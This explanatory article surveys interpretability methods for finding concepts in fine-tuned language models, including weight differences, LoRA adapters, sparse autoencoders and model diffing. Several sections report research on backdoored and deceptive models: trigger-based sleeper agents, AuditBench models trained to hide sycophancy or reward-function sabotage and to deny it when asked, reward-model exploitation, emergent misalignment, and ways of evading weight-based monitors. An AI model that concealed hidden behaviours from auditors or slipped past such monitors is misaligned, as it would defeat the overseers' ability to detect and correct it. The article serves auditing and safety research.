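# Finding concepts in fine-tuned language models and comparing models layer by layer

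## What changes when a language model is fine-tuned, and what counts as a concept inside it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers first train it on a large body of general writing. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions, declines certain requests or writes better code. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour. The base model for a round of fine-tuning is the model as it stood before that round, even if it had already been fine-tuned.

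Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights gives an exact and complete record of what changed. The record is nearly useless to read, since it consists of an enormous number of small, unlabeled values. Someone auditing the model wants a description like "it now complies with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appears". To get such a description from the numbers, the auditor has to know where the weights sit in the network and think carefully about what it means to find a concept there.

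### Inside a transformer layer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and each layer adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

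Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block then transforms the vector at each token separately. Writing h for the residual stream and leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give layer ℓ as:

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

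The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. In each head, two matrices (W_Q and W_K) determine how much weight the current token gives to each token it can attend to, a third (W_V) extracts information from those tokens, and a fourth, the output matrix W_O, turns the result into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. The MLP block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. W₁ expands the vector, typically to about four times its width, σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and W₂, the down-projection, returns the vector to its original width. The numbers in the expanded vector are the MLP's neurons. Many recent models add a gating matrix to this block, but the down-projection still produces the vector that is added to the residual stream.

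Within a layer, two matrices write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix W_O and the MLP down-projection W₂. If fine-tuning changes one of them by ΔW, the block's contribution for an incoming activation a (the vector of numbers the model has computed at that point for that input) shifts by exactly ΔW·a. A change to W_Q only alters which positions an attention head attends to, so its effect depends on the content at those positions. For this reason, *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which infers behaviour from weight changes, analyses only W_O and W₂.

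### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight is free to move. The weight difference at any given place is then the fine-tuned matrix minus the base model's matrix, and it has as many entries as the matrix itself. That is expensive to train and to store, and it led Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, to a cheaper method that is now very common. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original matrix frozen and trains a small add-on, the adapter, whose effect is

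ΔW = (α/r)BA

If the original matrix turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, then A is an r × d_in matrix and B is d_out × r. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them into a change in the output. The rank r is small, and α is a fixed constant that sets the scale of the change. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. After training, one can add ΔW to the original matrix, and the merged model runs as fast as the base model.

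GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues adapted, has a width of 12,288, so one square attention matrix holds about 151 million numbers. A rank-4 adapter for that matrix holds 98,304. Using such adapters on only the query and value matrices shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Those adapters did not change either of the two matrices that write to the residual stream. Adapters are now typically applied to more matrices, and *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) lists the output projection, one of those two, among the usual targets.

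A LoRA adapter can change the output of its matrix in at most r independent directions, which makes it attractive to inspect. But many different pairs of B and A give the same product, so their individual rows and columns may not mean anything.

### Ranking the directions of a change

The standard way round that ambiguity, and the standard way to put any weight difference in order, is the singular value decomposition. It rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

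ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and each singular value σ is a strength, ordered from largest to smallest. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The first piece takes the component of an activation a along v₁, multiplies it by σ₁, and outputs the result along u₁. The other pieces do the same with their own directions and strengths.

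If a weight difference has only two singular values, 5 and 1, an activation of length 1 along v₁ produces a change of length 5 along u₁, while one along v₂ produces a change of length 1 along u₂. The ordinary rank is 2 because it counts both directions equally. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, is (25 + 1)/25 = 1.04. It is close to 1 because the first direction holds 25/26, or 96%, of the sum of the squares, which researchers call the energy. If both values were 5, the stable rank would be 2.

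Real fine-tuning is much less tidy than this. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, and measured the updates to all 168 attention and MLP matrices. On average, the top direction held 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% in pure noise, measured as the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. By a crude count of singular values above 1% of the largest, the update used 97% of the available directions, close to the 99.6% for noise, yet its stable rank was 4.5 times lower. Both measurements are right, because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones that holds most of the energy. A researcher who inspects only the first few directions therefore sees the most concentrated part of the change, but only a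 minority of the whole.

A concentrated update is not necessarily meaningful, either. In the same experiments, the most concentrated update came from training on Wikipedia articles with their words in scrambled order. Altaf also subtracted the main released base model of OLMo 2 1B from the released fine-tuned version. The two turned out to be unrelated (the cosine similarity of their weights was 0.00), but their difference had almost the same stable rank as the genuine fine-tuning update. Researchers can use a low stable rank to decide where to look first, but not to confirm that one model descends from the other.

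### What researchers mean by a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across different contexts. The word "bank" is therefore not a concept, but "financial institution" is, since its meaning stays the same from one sentence to the next. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept more formally, as a hidden variable behind a text, such as its tense, topic or sentiment. Each value of that variable is an attribute that a human can interpret. The definitions differ on whether a concept must make sense to people. Barez and colleagues don't require this, and allow for units of information that a network uses but that people have no words for. This matters for studying fine-tuning because a search for nameable concepts will miss any part of the change that has no ready name.

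Researchers call the internal counterpart of a concept a "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the word for a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary and a node in a circuit. Researchers initially favoured neurons, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, which makes a one-line description of such a neuron misleading.

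Directions are now the more common unit. If d is the direction for formal language, then the dot product of d with an activation should measure how formal the text is at that point, and adding d to the activation should make the output more formal. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream space, adjust every matrix to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, which is another reason to prefer directions to single coordinates there. Some concepts are not represented linearly, and Barez and colleagues, who cite a good number of counterexamples, treat linear directions as a useful approximation.

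A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many directions at once, without anyone specifying them beforehand. Researchers run a model over a lot of text, collect its activations at one layer, and train a small network to rebuild each activation h as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. The dictionary has many more entries than h has dimensions. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of the weights z, so that only a few entries are active for any one token. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers work out what it stands for from the texts that activate it. (A crosscoder is a dictionary of this kind trained on two models together.) An SAE can only learn from the activations its training text produces. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the dictionary will have no entry for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour tied to a secret trigger) if the backdoor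 hardly ever fires in that text.

### Decoding a concept, naming it, and showing that it causes behaviour

A report that someone has found a concept in a model can mean three different things, and they call for different evidence.

A concept may count as being inside a model if it can be decoded from the model's activations. Researchers test this by training a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations alone whether the concept is present in the input. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. That is enough for some purposes, such as detecting when a backdoor has been triggered. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The experimenters computed the average difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions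 such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. This single direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance, though it doesn't explain how the backdoor works.

A second claim is that the concept can be named. Usually a language model receives the text snippets that most activate a neuron or a latent and writes a description of what they share. To test the description, another model uses it to predict the neuron's or latent's activity on other text. Descriptions can do poorly on this test. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that the best-known early attempt covered all 307,200 neurons of the 2019 model GPT-2 XL, but only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more out of 1.

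The logit lens is a quicker way to find a label. At the end of a transformer, an output matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies that same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, or to an output direction u taken from a weight difference, and lists the top-scoring tokens. If they are mostly football words, "football" is a plausible label. The method assumes that earlier layers represent things along the same directions as the last layer, which is only partly true. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) found that the directions of most features change substantially from layer to layer. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, corrects for these changes.

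Finally, to test a claim that a concept's representation causes behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model generates text, or remove the activations' component along that vector, and observe how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy part of the activations from one input into the run on another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares patching with probing in a small image model fine-tuned to count objects. In the middle layers, copying the activation of one object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although probes could recover little about the count from such activations. In the final layers, probes on the object activations were more than 90% accurate, but patching those activations had no effect.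 The model is not a language model and the task is a toy, but each test found something the other missed, so neither can replace the other.

Interventions also have limits. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may carry the same information in several places, so it may still use that information even if deleting one copy has no effect. Similarly, a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

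### Model organisms and the idea of model diffing

All of these methods need test cases with a known answer. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour, so that they can check whether a method finds it. They usually train it either on documents that describe the behaviour or on transcripts that show it. The documents might be invented news articles, manuals or forum posts stating that the model recommends a certain brand whenever travel comes up. Because none of them shows the model making the recommendation, the behaviour appears only if the model generalises from description to conduct. The transcripts are conversations in which an assistant makes the recommendation.

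This way of testing methods is older than most of the methods. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's 2019 post on the interpretability researcher's thinking, describes an "auditing game" at the AI company OpenAI. One researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it classified images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

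The same post mentions model diffing, which it defines as a systematic way to compare models and determine how their high-level concepts differ. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, which Olah led, in 2018, and mention a talk Olah gave on it in 2019. Their note, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2024, compares model diffing to software review. Programmers review a new version of a program by reading the diff, the list of lines that changed, and one might review a model's safety in the same way, against a version already in use. The note also introduced the crosscoder as a tool for model diffing. The approach relies on the hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves the rest of the model mostly as it was. There was some support for this in earlier work, which had found that SAEs trained on a base model largely carry over to its fine-tuned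 versions.

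## Can a concept be read directly from the change in the weights?

An auditor can compute the weight change ΔW and rank its directions using only the fine-tuned model and its base model, without the training data. Whether those directions mean anything depends on how training produces them.

### Why the strongest directions might carry the lesson

Zhong and Raghunathan work out the simplest case. Suppose training adjusts a single matrix M on a single example, which always reaches M as the same vector v. The loss depends on M only through the product Mv, so its gradient with respect to M is gvᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to Mv. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of this. The vector g changes as the model learns but v does not, so after T steps the total change is

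ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

This matrix has rank one. Its only input direction is the example's activation, v, and its only output direction is the sum of all the corrections. An auditor who decomposed the matrix would recover the whole learned rule, which is to add this sum to the output when the input resembles v.

Real training uses many examples, and v drifts as earlier layers change, so the update becomes a sum of many such products. A direction is among the largest in that sum only if many examples push the same way. A backdoor trigger that appears word for word in hundreds of examples is much more likely to produce such a direction than a general improvement in helpfulness. A single edit changes the weights along relatively few directions. In *Behemoth* (2026), full fine-tuning on one edit, in a small model whose matrices have a full rank of 256, produced changes with an effective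 rank below 40, where effective rank is the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the change.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, seems to come closer to the ideal. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the first singular component of each weight difference, rescaled it to the size of the full update, and added it to the base model. On reasoning benchmarks, the resulting model reached about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on average. That ratio includes what the base model could already do, so it somewhat overstates the single component's contribution. Models that had learned from worked examples or from another model's outputs needed many more components. The experiment tested what is enough to reproduce a skill, so it doesn't show what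 the direction means.

Altaf gives reasons for caution about ordinary fine-tuning. He compared the 16 strongest output directions from pairs of training runs, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0.02 to 0.04. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, two runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.32, and two runs on different kinds scored 0.20 to 0.22, so most of the overlap above chance had little to do with the content of the training data. The gap was much wider on a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, where runs on the same kind of data scored 0.34 to 0.51 and runs on different kinds scored 0.12 to 0.13.

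Altaf also trained one model on preferences between pairs of answers, and another on the same pairs with half the preferences swapped at random, which left no net preference to learn. Their top directions overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as for two runs on the original preferences (0.28). Only a comparison that kept track of the sign of the changes could distinguish training on the original preferences from training on the half-swapped ones.

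### Weight Watch

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, Weight Watch, first uses the directions to flag activations, which doesn't require the directions to be readable. For every layer, it takes the weight differences of the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each, giving 40 per layer. These directions lie in the same space as the residual stream, so a monitor can compare them directly with the model's activations.

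While the fine-tuned model handles ordinary conversations, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between each direction and the activation at each token. It stores the lowest and highest values for each direction, keeping separate ranges for the user's text and the assistant's. If the similarity at any token in a new conversation falls outside the stored range by more than 0.01, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range to include the new value.

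If n conversations come from the same source, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting the record high for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting the record low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,200 directions and 50,000 conversations, that is 4.8%. The measured rates were lower, presumably because one odd conversation tends to break several records.

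Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all built on Llama 2 7B and trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the time the model had replied. The false alarm rate stayed below 1% throughout, on both ordinary conversations and a standard exam-style benchmark.

The ninth was a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". The monitor flagged 27% of its triggered prompts, and 67% once the model had replied. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the misses to the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges, in which two of the three triggers are common. When they retrained the model with three invented words as triggers, the figures rose to 53% and 70%, so common words explain some of the misses but evidently not all.

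One successful tripwire comes from a backdoored model whose makers had poisoned the human-feedback stage of its training. Zhong and Raghunathan took 313 harmful prompts, had another model write a harmless counterpart to each, and ran them all with and without the trigger. A single direction, the twelfth strongest in the attention output difference at layer 4, cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis of the activations alone, which finds the directions of greatest variation, also separated them when 313 harmful prompts carried the trigger, but failed when only ten did. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor is unlikely to have even one prompt with the trigger. Because the direction ranked twelfth, someone who inspected only the top few would have missed it.

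A cruder comparison with the base model works less well than Weight Watch. Zhong and Raghunathan flagged prompts on which the two models' activations differed most in overall size. Across the five models trained on poisoned feedback, this caught 12% to 97% of triggered prompts, while Weight Watch caught 99% to 100%. Safety training had also changed these models' activations, and the overall size of a difference doesn't show whether safety training or the poisoning caused it.

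The method also works on models that developers fine-tuned to forget some knowledge, though less consistently. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a model trained to forget those topics.

The method depends on having the right base model. Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the test on the five models with poisoned feedback, decomposing the fine-tuned weights without first subtracting the base model's. With a false alarm rate of about 10%, the monitor caught every triggered conversation for two models, 43% and 45% for two others, and 7% for the last, which is worse than flagging at random. They suspect that noise left over from the random starting weights hides the newer changes. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method could reorder the model's hidden dimensions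 so that its weights no longer line up with the base model's, although the unusually large difference would be a warning sign.

### Putting names to the directions

An audit requires someone to interpret each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the released chat versions of three models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity, and had GPT-5.1 summarise ten from each end in at most ten words. They then counted keywords in the roughly 1,000 labels for each model. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the labels could be checked against a sample of 3,000 examples, which a language model sorted by topic. The last column gives each topic's share of the instruction examples.

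| Word in the label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama | Share of OLMo's instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 | 1.1% |
| math or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 | 7.7% |
| translation | 37 | 86 | 24 | 5.6% |
| emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| politics | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3.7% |
| marketing | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.8% |

Some of the labels led to discoveries about the models' behaviour. Qwen had by far the most emoji directions. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, it used one in half its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Zhong and Raghunathan had found no earlier mention of this tendency. The Midjourney labels were also a surprise, and OLMo's data contains a small number of Midjourney prompts.

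The label counts are a poor guide to what was in the data, though. Marketing made up nearly 6% of OLMo's instruction examples and appears in two labels, while Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appears in three. Politics has no label. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data can be present without changing behaviour, and point out that OLMo remained weak at mathematics (8.5% on a school-level test) despite plenty of mathematical examples. They may well be right, but while an auditor can follow up a label as a lead, a missing label still isn't evidence that a topic was absent from the data.

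Many labels are also close to useless. Between 47% and 67% of them, depending on the model, contain the word "multilingual", and a typical one says that replies break off at common short words. This is because a label has to cover a direction's ten most extreme conversations, which may have little in common. For one Llama direction, two of the ten were about Chinese political doctrine, and the subjects of the others included PowerShell, PyTorch, a Japanese menu and the First World War. Someone who read only the top conversation would have called it a political direction, but the ten-word label mentioned only text that stops in mid-sentence.

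The labels also come from text. Weight Watch uses the weights to choose which directions to examine and a million conversations to label them. Naming a direction without any data is easier for image models. CLIP, a widely used model, places images and captions in a shared space, so one can compare a direction in its image encoder with the vectors for ordinary phrases. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the matrix through which each attention head reads and writes, and expresses each singular vector as a weighted sum of a few phrases from a large list. The phrases must reconstruct the vector and be close in meaning. The phrases for one vector were "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

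They tested such names by intervening on the original model. Removing the vectors whose phrases described backgrounds raised accuracy on the hardest group of a bird-recognition test from 48% to 71%, while removing the same number of random vectors lowered it slightly. They then fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds and decomposed the weight differences. A language model judged most of the resulting phrases relevant to the training topic, among them "alpine flowers", "english bulldog" and "chiffchaff". This is probably the clearest case of reading a fine-tuning topic directly from ΔW, but the evidence for that step is only the relevance judgement, not an intervention. Language models have no ready-made list of phrase vectors to compare with their internal directions, although other researchers have extracted keywords from adapters that teach a single skill.

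### AuditBench and rank truncation

A backdoor with a fixed trigger is an unusually well-defined target. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder set of tests, with 56 model organisms built on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. Each behaviour has four models, which combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to reveal it.

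Sheshadri and colleagues taught a behaviour by training a rank-64 LoRA adapter on either 40,000 invented documents describing it or 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Many of these models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the team froze the first adapter and trained a second one not to confess. One version trained the model to imitate answers with the confession edited out. A tougher version, KTO, also penalised the original confessions. The finished model adds the two adapters together.

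An automated investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a helper model write many opening passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that read the target's activations raised the rate on the easiest models from 40% to 47% on average, but lowered it slightly on those with the tougher secrecy training.

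None of these tools used the base model. SVD rank truncation, a very simple weight-based method from 2026, does. It replaces each adapter matrix ΔW with its first singular component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and the resulting model is then asked about itself. Each of the 56 truncated models answered 15 questions inviting a confession, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. The experiment was repeated nine times. The guesses were right 85% to 98% of the time for models trained on documents, but 18% to 38% of the time for models trained on transcripts, which is no better than ordinary questioning.

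In one example, the model that favours Anthropic researchers gave a bland answer about sometimes hedging too much. After truncation, it answered that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain credentials, and suggested testing this with different personas. These results are not fully comparable with the benchmark's own, because GPT-5 is a different investigator and worked from a fixed set of answers. Asking the untruncated models the same questions, with the same investigator, would isolate the effect of truncation.

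The researchers suggest that the strongest component holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confessing, so truncation keeps the behaviour and discards that training. In an adapter that they examined closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, which means that the first component held at least half the energy. They call the explanation speculative and the mechanism unverified, and say that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate two behaviours so neatly. AuditBench's construction may also help, because its models are the sum of a behaviour adapter and a secrecy adapter, which might be easier to separate than changes made in one continuous round of training. The separation can't be perfectly clean, though, because the secrecy training also included demonstrations of the behaviour.

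Two things might explain the failure on transcripts. First, the training documents explicitly describe the model's behaviour, and models trained on them confessed 59% of the time before the secrecy training, compared with 10.5% for models trained on transcripts. Truncation can at best restore a model to its state before the secrecy training, so it won't help if the model could not describe its behaviour at that point. Second, the transcript adapters had less concentrated matrices, so the behaviour may be spread over several components. Results were poorest for behaviours that appear only in special circumstances, such as slipping flaws into reward functions.

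A follow-up on a different model suggests that the method depends heavily on there being only one thing to find. This model had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For instance, it might write "15.0 push-ups" because reward models supposedly score decimals higher. With one component per matrix, the investigator found none of the biases. With two, it found three. With three, it again found three, but also worked out that they had to do with reward models. Its ten guesses could have named at most ten biases, and this was a brief experiment on one model. Still, the results fit the idea that several learned behaviors need several components, and an auditor doesn't know in advance how many behaviors there are.

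It is also unclear whether the technique would work outside LoRA, because full fine-tuning produces a differently shaped spectrum. In the fully fine-tuned model that Altaf measured, truncation would discard about 96% of the energy. Given what Cai and colleagues found, the technique may work better on models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Large weights that do no useful work

A more basic obstacle to reading weights would remain even if every direction had a clear name. A large weight can connect two understandable things and still play no useful part in what the model does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a study from Anthropic, shows this in a transformer small enough to examine almost completely, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

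They first rewrote the model in terms of understandable parts: tokens, positions in the text, and 4,096 features from a sparse dictionary that replaces the MLP. They then multiplied the matrices between two parts to get the direct effect of one on the other, which they call a virtual weight. The rewritten model has about 331 million virtual weights.

For example, the word ACETYLCHOLINE appears in capitals in the training text, and the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. It exists because thousands of tokens and features share a residual stream only 256 numbers wide. Their directions can't all be perpendicular, so strengthening a useful connection unavoidably creates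 others. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

To identify such weights, they measured effectiveness and helpfulness. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over a large body of text. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, because other parts of the model consistently outweigh its effect. A weight's size was generally an unreliable guide, though not always a bad one. The largest weights for a Chinese text feature were sensible connections, while those for a feature for the ends of French words pointed to Arabic script.

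Discarding the weak connections helps only partly. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of virtual weights and raise the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But nearly half of the weights they sampled were helpful on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. They suspect that the solution is a better set of parts, because other ways of ranking the weights in the current set are unlikely to do much better.

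The study measured interference in the weights of one complete model, and nobody has yet done the same for a weight difference. The same crowding should affect a weight difference, though, because fine-tuning's changes pass through the same narrow residual stream. Strengthening one association will therefore disturb others that share its directions. When an auditor applies the logit lens to an output direction of ΔW, the resulting list of tokens is a list of virtual weights, and its top entries may be words that the change never makes the model say. The auditor could identify these words by measuring effectiveness and helpfulness, but both are averages over text, and for a hidden behaviour that text would have to include the inputs that trigger it.

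## Are single adapter directions or single neurons readable?

A singular value decomposition splits a weight difference into parts after training, but a LoRA adapter is already split into r internal channels, which researchers often call latents. Each channel has a row of A, which determines what it responds to, and a column of B, which determines what it writes. If every channel had a clear meaning, interpreting an adapter would only require describing what activates each channel and what effect it has.

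### Why a channel of an ordinary adapter has no fixed meaning

The channels of an ordinary adapter are partly arbitrary, as Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

An adapter built from BM⁻¹ and MA has different channels from the original but the same ΔW, so the model behaves identically with either.

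Suppose a rank-2 adapter has one channel that measures how French a text is and writes the vector b₁, which makes replies more polite. Its other channel measures how legal the text is and writes b₂, which makes the model cite statutes. On a text that scores 3 for French and 1 for law, the adapter adds 3b₁ + b₂ (leaving out the constant α/r). Now mix the channels using the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose inverse is half of itself. The first new channel measures the sum of the two scores, 4, and writes ½(b₁ + b₂). The second measures their difference, 2, and writes ½(b₁ − b₂). Together they add

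4 · ½(b₁ + b₂) + 2 · ½(b₁ − b₂) = 3b₁ + b₂

Someone who inspected the second adapter would accurately report one channel for "French or legal text" and another for "French text that isn't legal". But the two adapters have the same loss on any data, so the training objective doesn't favour the more readable one.

The singular value decomposition resolves this ambiguity by requiring perpendicular directions, but that requirement is a convention, not a finding about the model. If French and legal text lie along directions that aren't perpendicular, the decomposition must misrepresent at least one of them. If all four vectors in the example have length 1 and each pair is perpendicular, both singular values equal 1, and the decomposition can return either the tidy channels or the mixed ones.

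### Rank-1 adapters as instruments

When r = 1, the matrix M is a single non-zero number, so it can only rescale the channel or flip its sign. The adapter therefore has one input direction and one output direction, each determined up to scale and sign.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used such adapters to study a model fine-tuned for reasoning. They trained two versions of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek R1. In one version, they trained every weight. In the other, they trained a rank-1 adapter on each of the seven attention and MLP matrices in every layer. These 448 adapters had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model. The adapter version recovered 73% of full fine-tuning's improvement on the AIME mathematics competition, 86% on a broader mathematics test and 90% on a set of hard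 science questions. The AIME figure is based on very few questions. The competition has 30 problems a year, and the scores correspond to 7 correct answers for the original model, 15 with the adapters and 18 after full fine-tuning.

Everything the adapters contribute passes through 448 numbers per token, one per adapter. To label each adapter, Ward and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the 64 passages that activated that adapter most. GPT-5-mini wrote a description of at most ten words and judged whether the passages fitted it. One adapter responded to "Wait", the word with which reasoning models often begin to reconsider, another to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the position numbers in chemical names. But GPT-5-mini rated only 22% of the adapters as cleanly monosemantic, meaning they had one specific and obvious meaning. The rate was about the same for ordinary neurons in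 the original model, although the adapters responded more often to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases used in reasoning.

We should expect a low rate, because everything a rank-1 adapter's matrix learns has to pass through a single channel. Ward and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers as one vector. It learned about 2,000 usable features, and the same judge rated 62% of them as cleanly monosemantic and another 22% as broad but consistent. The features included one for "Hmm", one for the word "is" used as an equals sign, and one for the formula for the volume of a sphere. Combinations of adapters thus seem easier to name than single adapters. Part of the improvement may come from dividing the same text among over four times as many features, since a narrower feature is easier to describe in ten words.

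These labels describe when an adapter is active, but there is only weak evidence that the named directions affect the model's behavior. Steering with them had little visible effect until they were more than 50 times stronger than normal, when the model kept writing "Wait," and backtracking. The team calls this result inconclusive. Removing adapters showed more clearly that much of the skill is in the MLP blocks, although it didn't test the labels. Without any MLP adapters, the model scored below the original on one of the three tests, whereas without any attention adapters it still did better than the original.

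Researchers have also used rank-1 adapters to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, misbehaves on unrelated subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with nine rank-1 adapters. They concluded from the adapters' activations that six contribute to general misbehaviour and two only to misbehaviour in the domain of the training data.

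An adapter's output direction can still be misleading. The post *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, on the same research, describes a model misaligned by a single rank-1 adapter. The adapter's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the post's main misalignment direction, which was extracted from another fine-tuned model's activations. An auditor who compared the two would have found no match. Later layers transform whatever an adapter writes, so its output direction need not resemble the concept it eventually brings about.

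A small adapter may not be a fair stand-in for ordinary fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares the two on Qwen2.5-32B with identical insecure code. A rank-32 adapter produced broad misalignment and full fine-tuning did not. The shift in the model's activations had a cosine similarity with a misalignment direction of +0.17 with a rank-1 adapter and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. With an independently built direction, the sign changed for the models trained from the instruct version, but the ordering of the methods stayed the same. The two methods can evidently change a model in different ways even with the same data, so the fact that Ward's adapters nearly match full fine-tuning on benchmarks is not much evidence that they work the same way inside.

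### The rotation of the write vector

A rank-1 adapter has only one write vector, the single column of its B matrix, so the vector is easy to track during training. Edward Turner and colleagues tracked it in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and linked a rotation of the vector to the onset of misaligned behaviour. If the link were reliable, a developer could detect misalignment during fine-tuning by measuring the vector's rotation, without any test questions.

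The rotation of the B vector doesn't appear to be a reliable sign of what the model is learning. Masiak and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Isayama and colleagues, who found that the rotation also appears when the training data is benign. This makes sense because B starts at zero, so it has no direction until the first updates give it one, and it will turn whenever later updates point in a different direction, whatever the training data.

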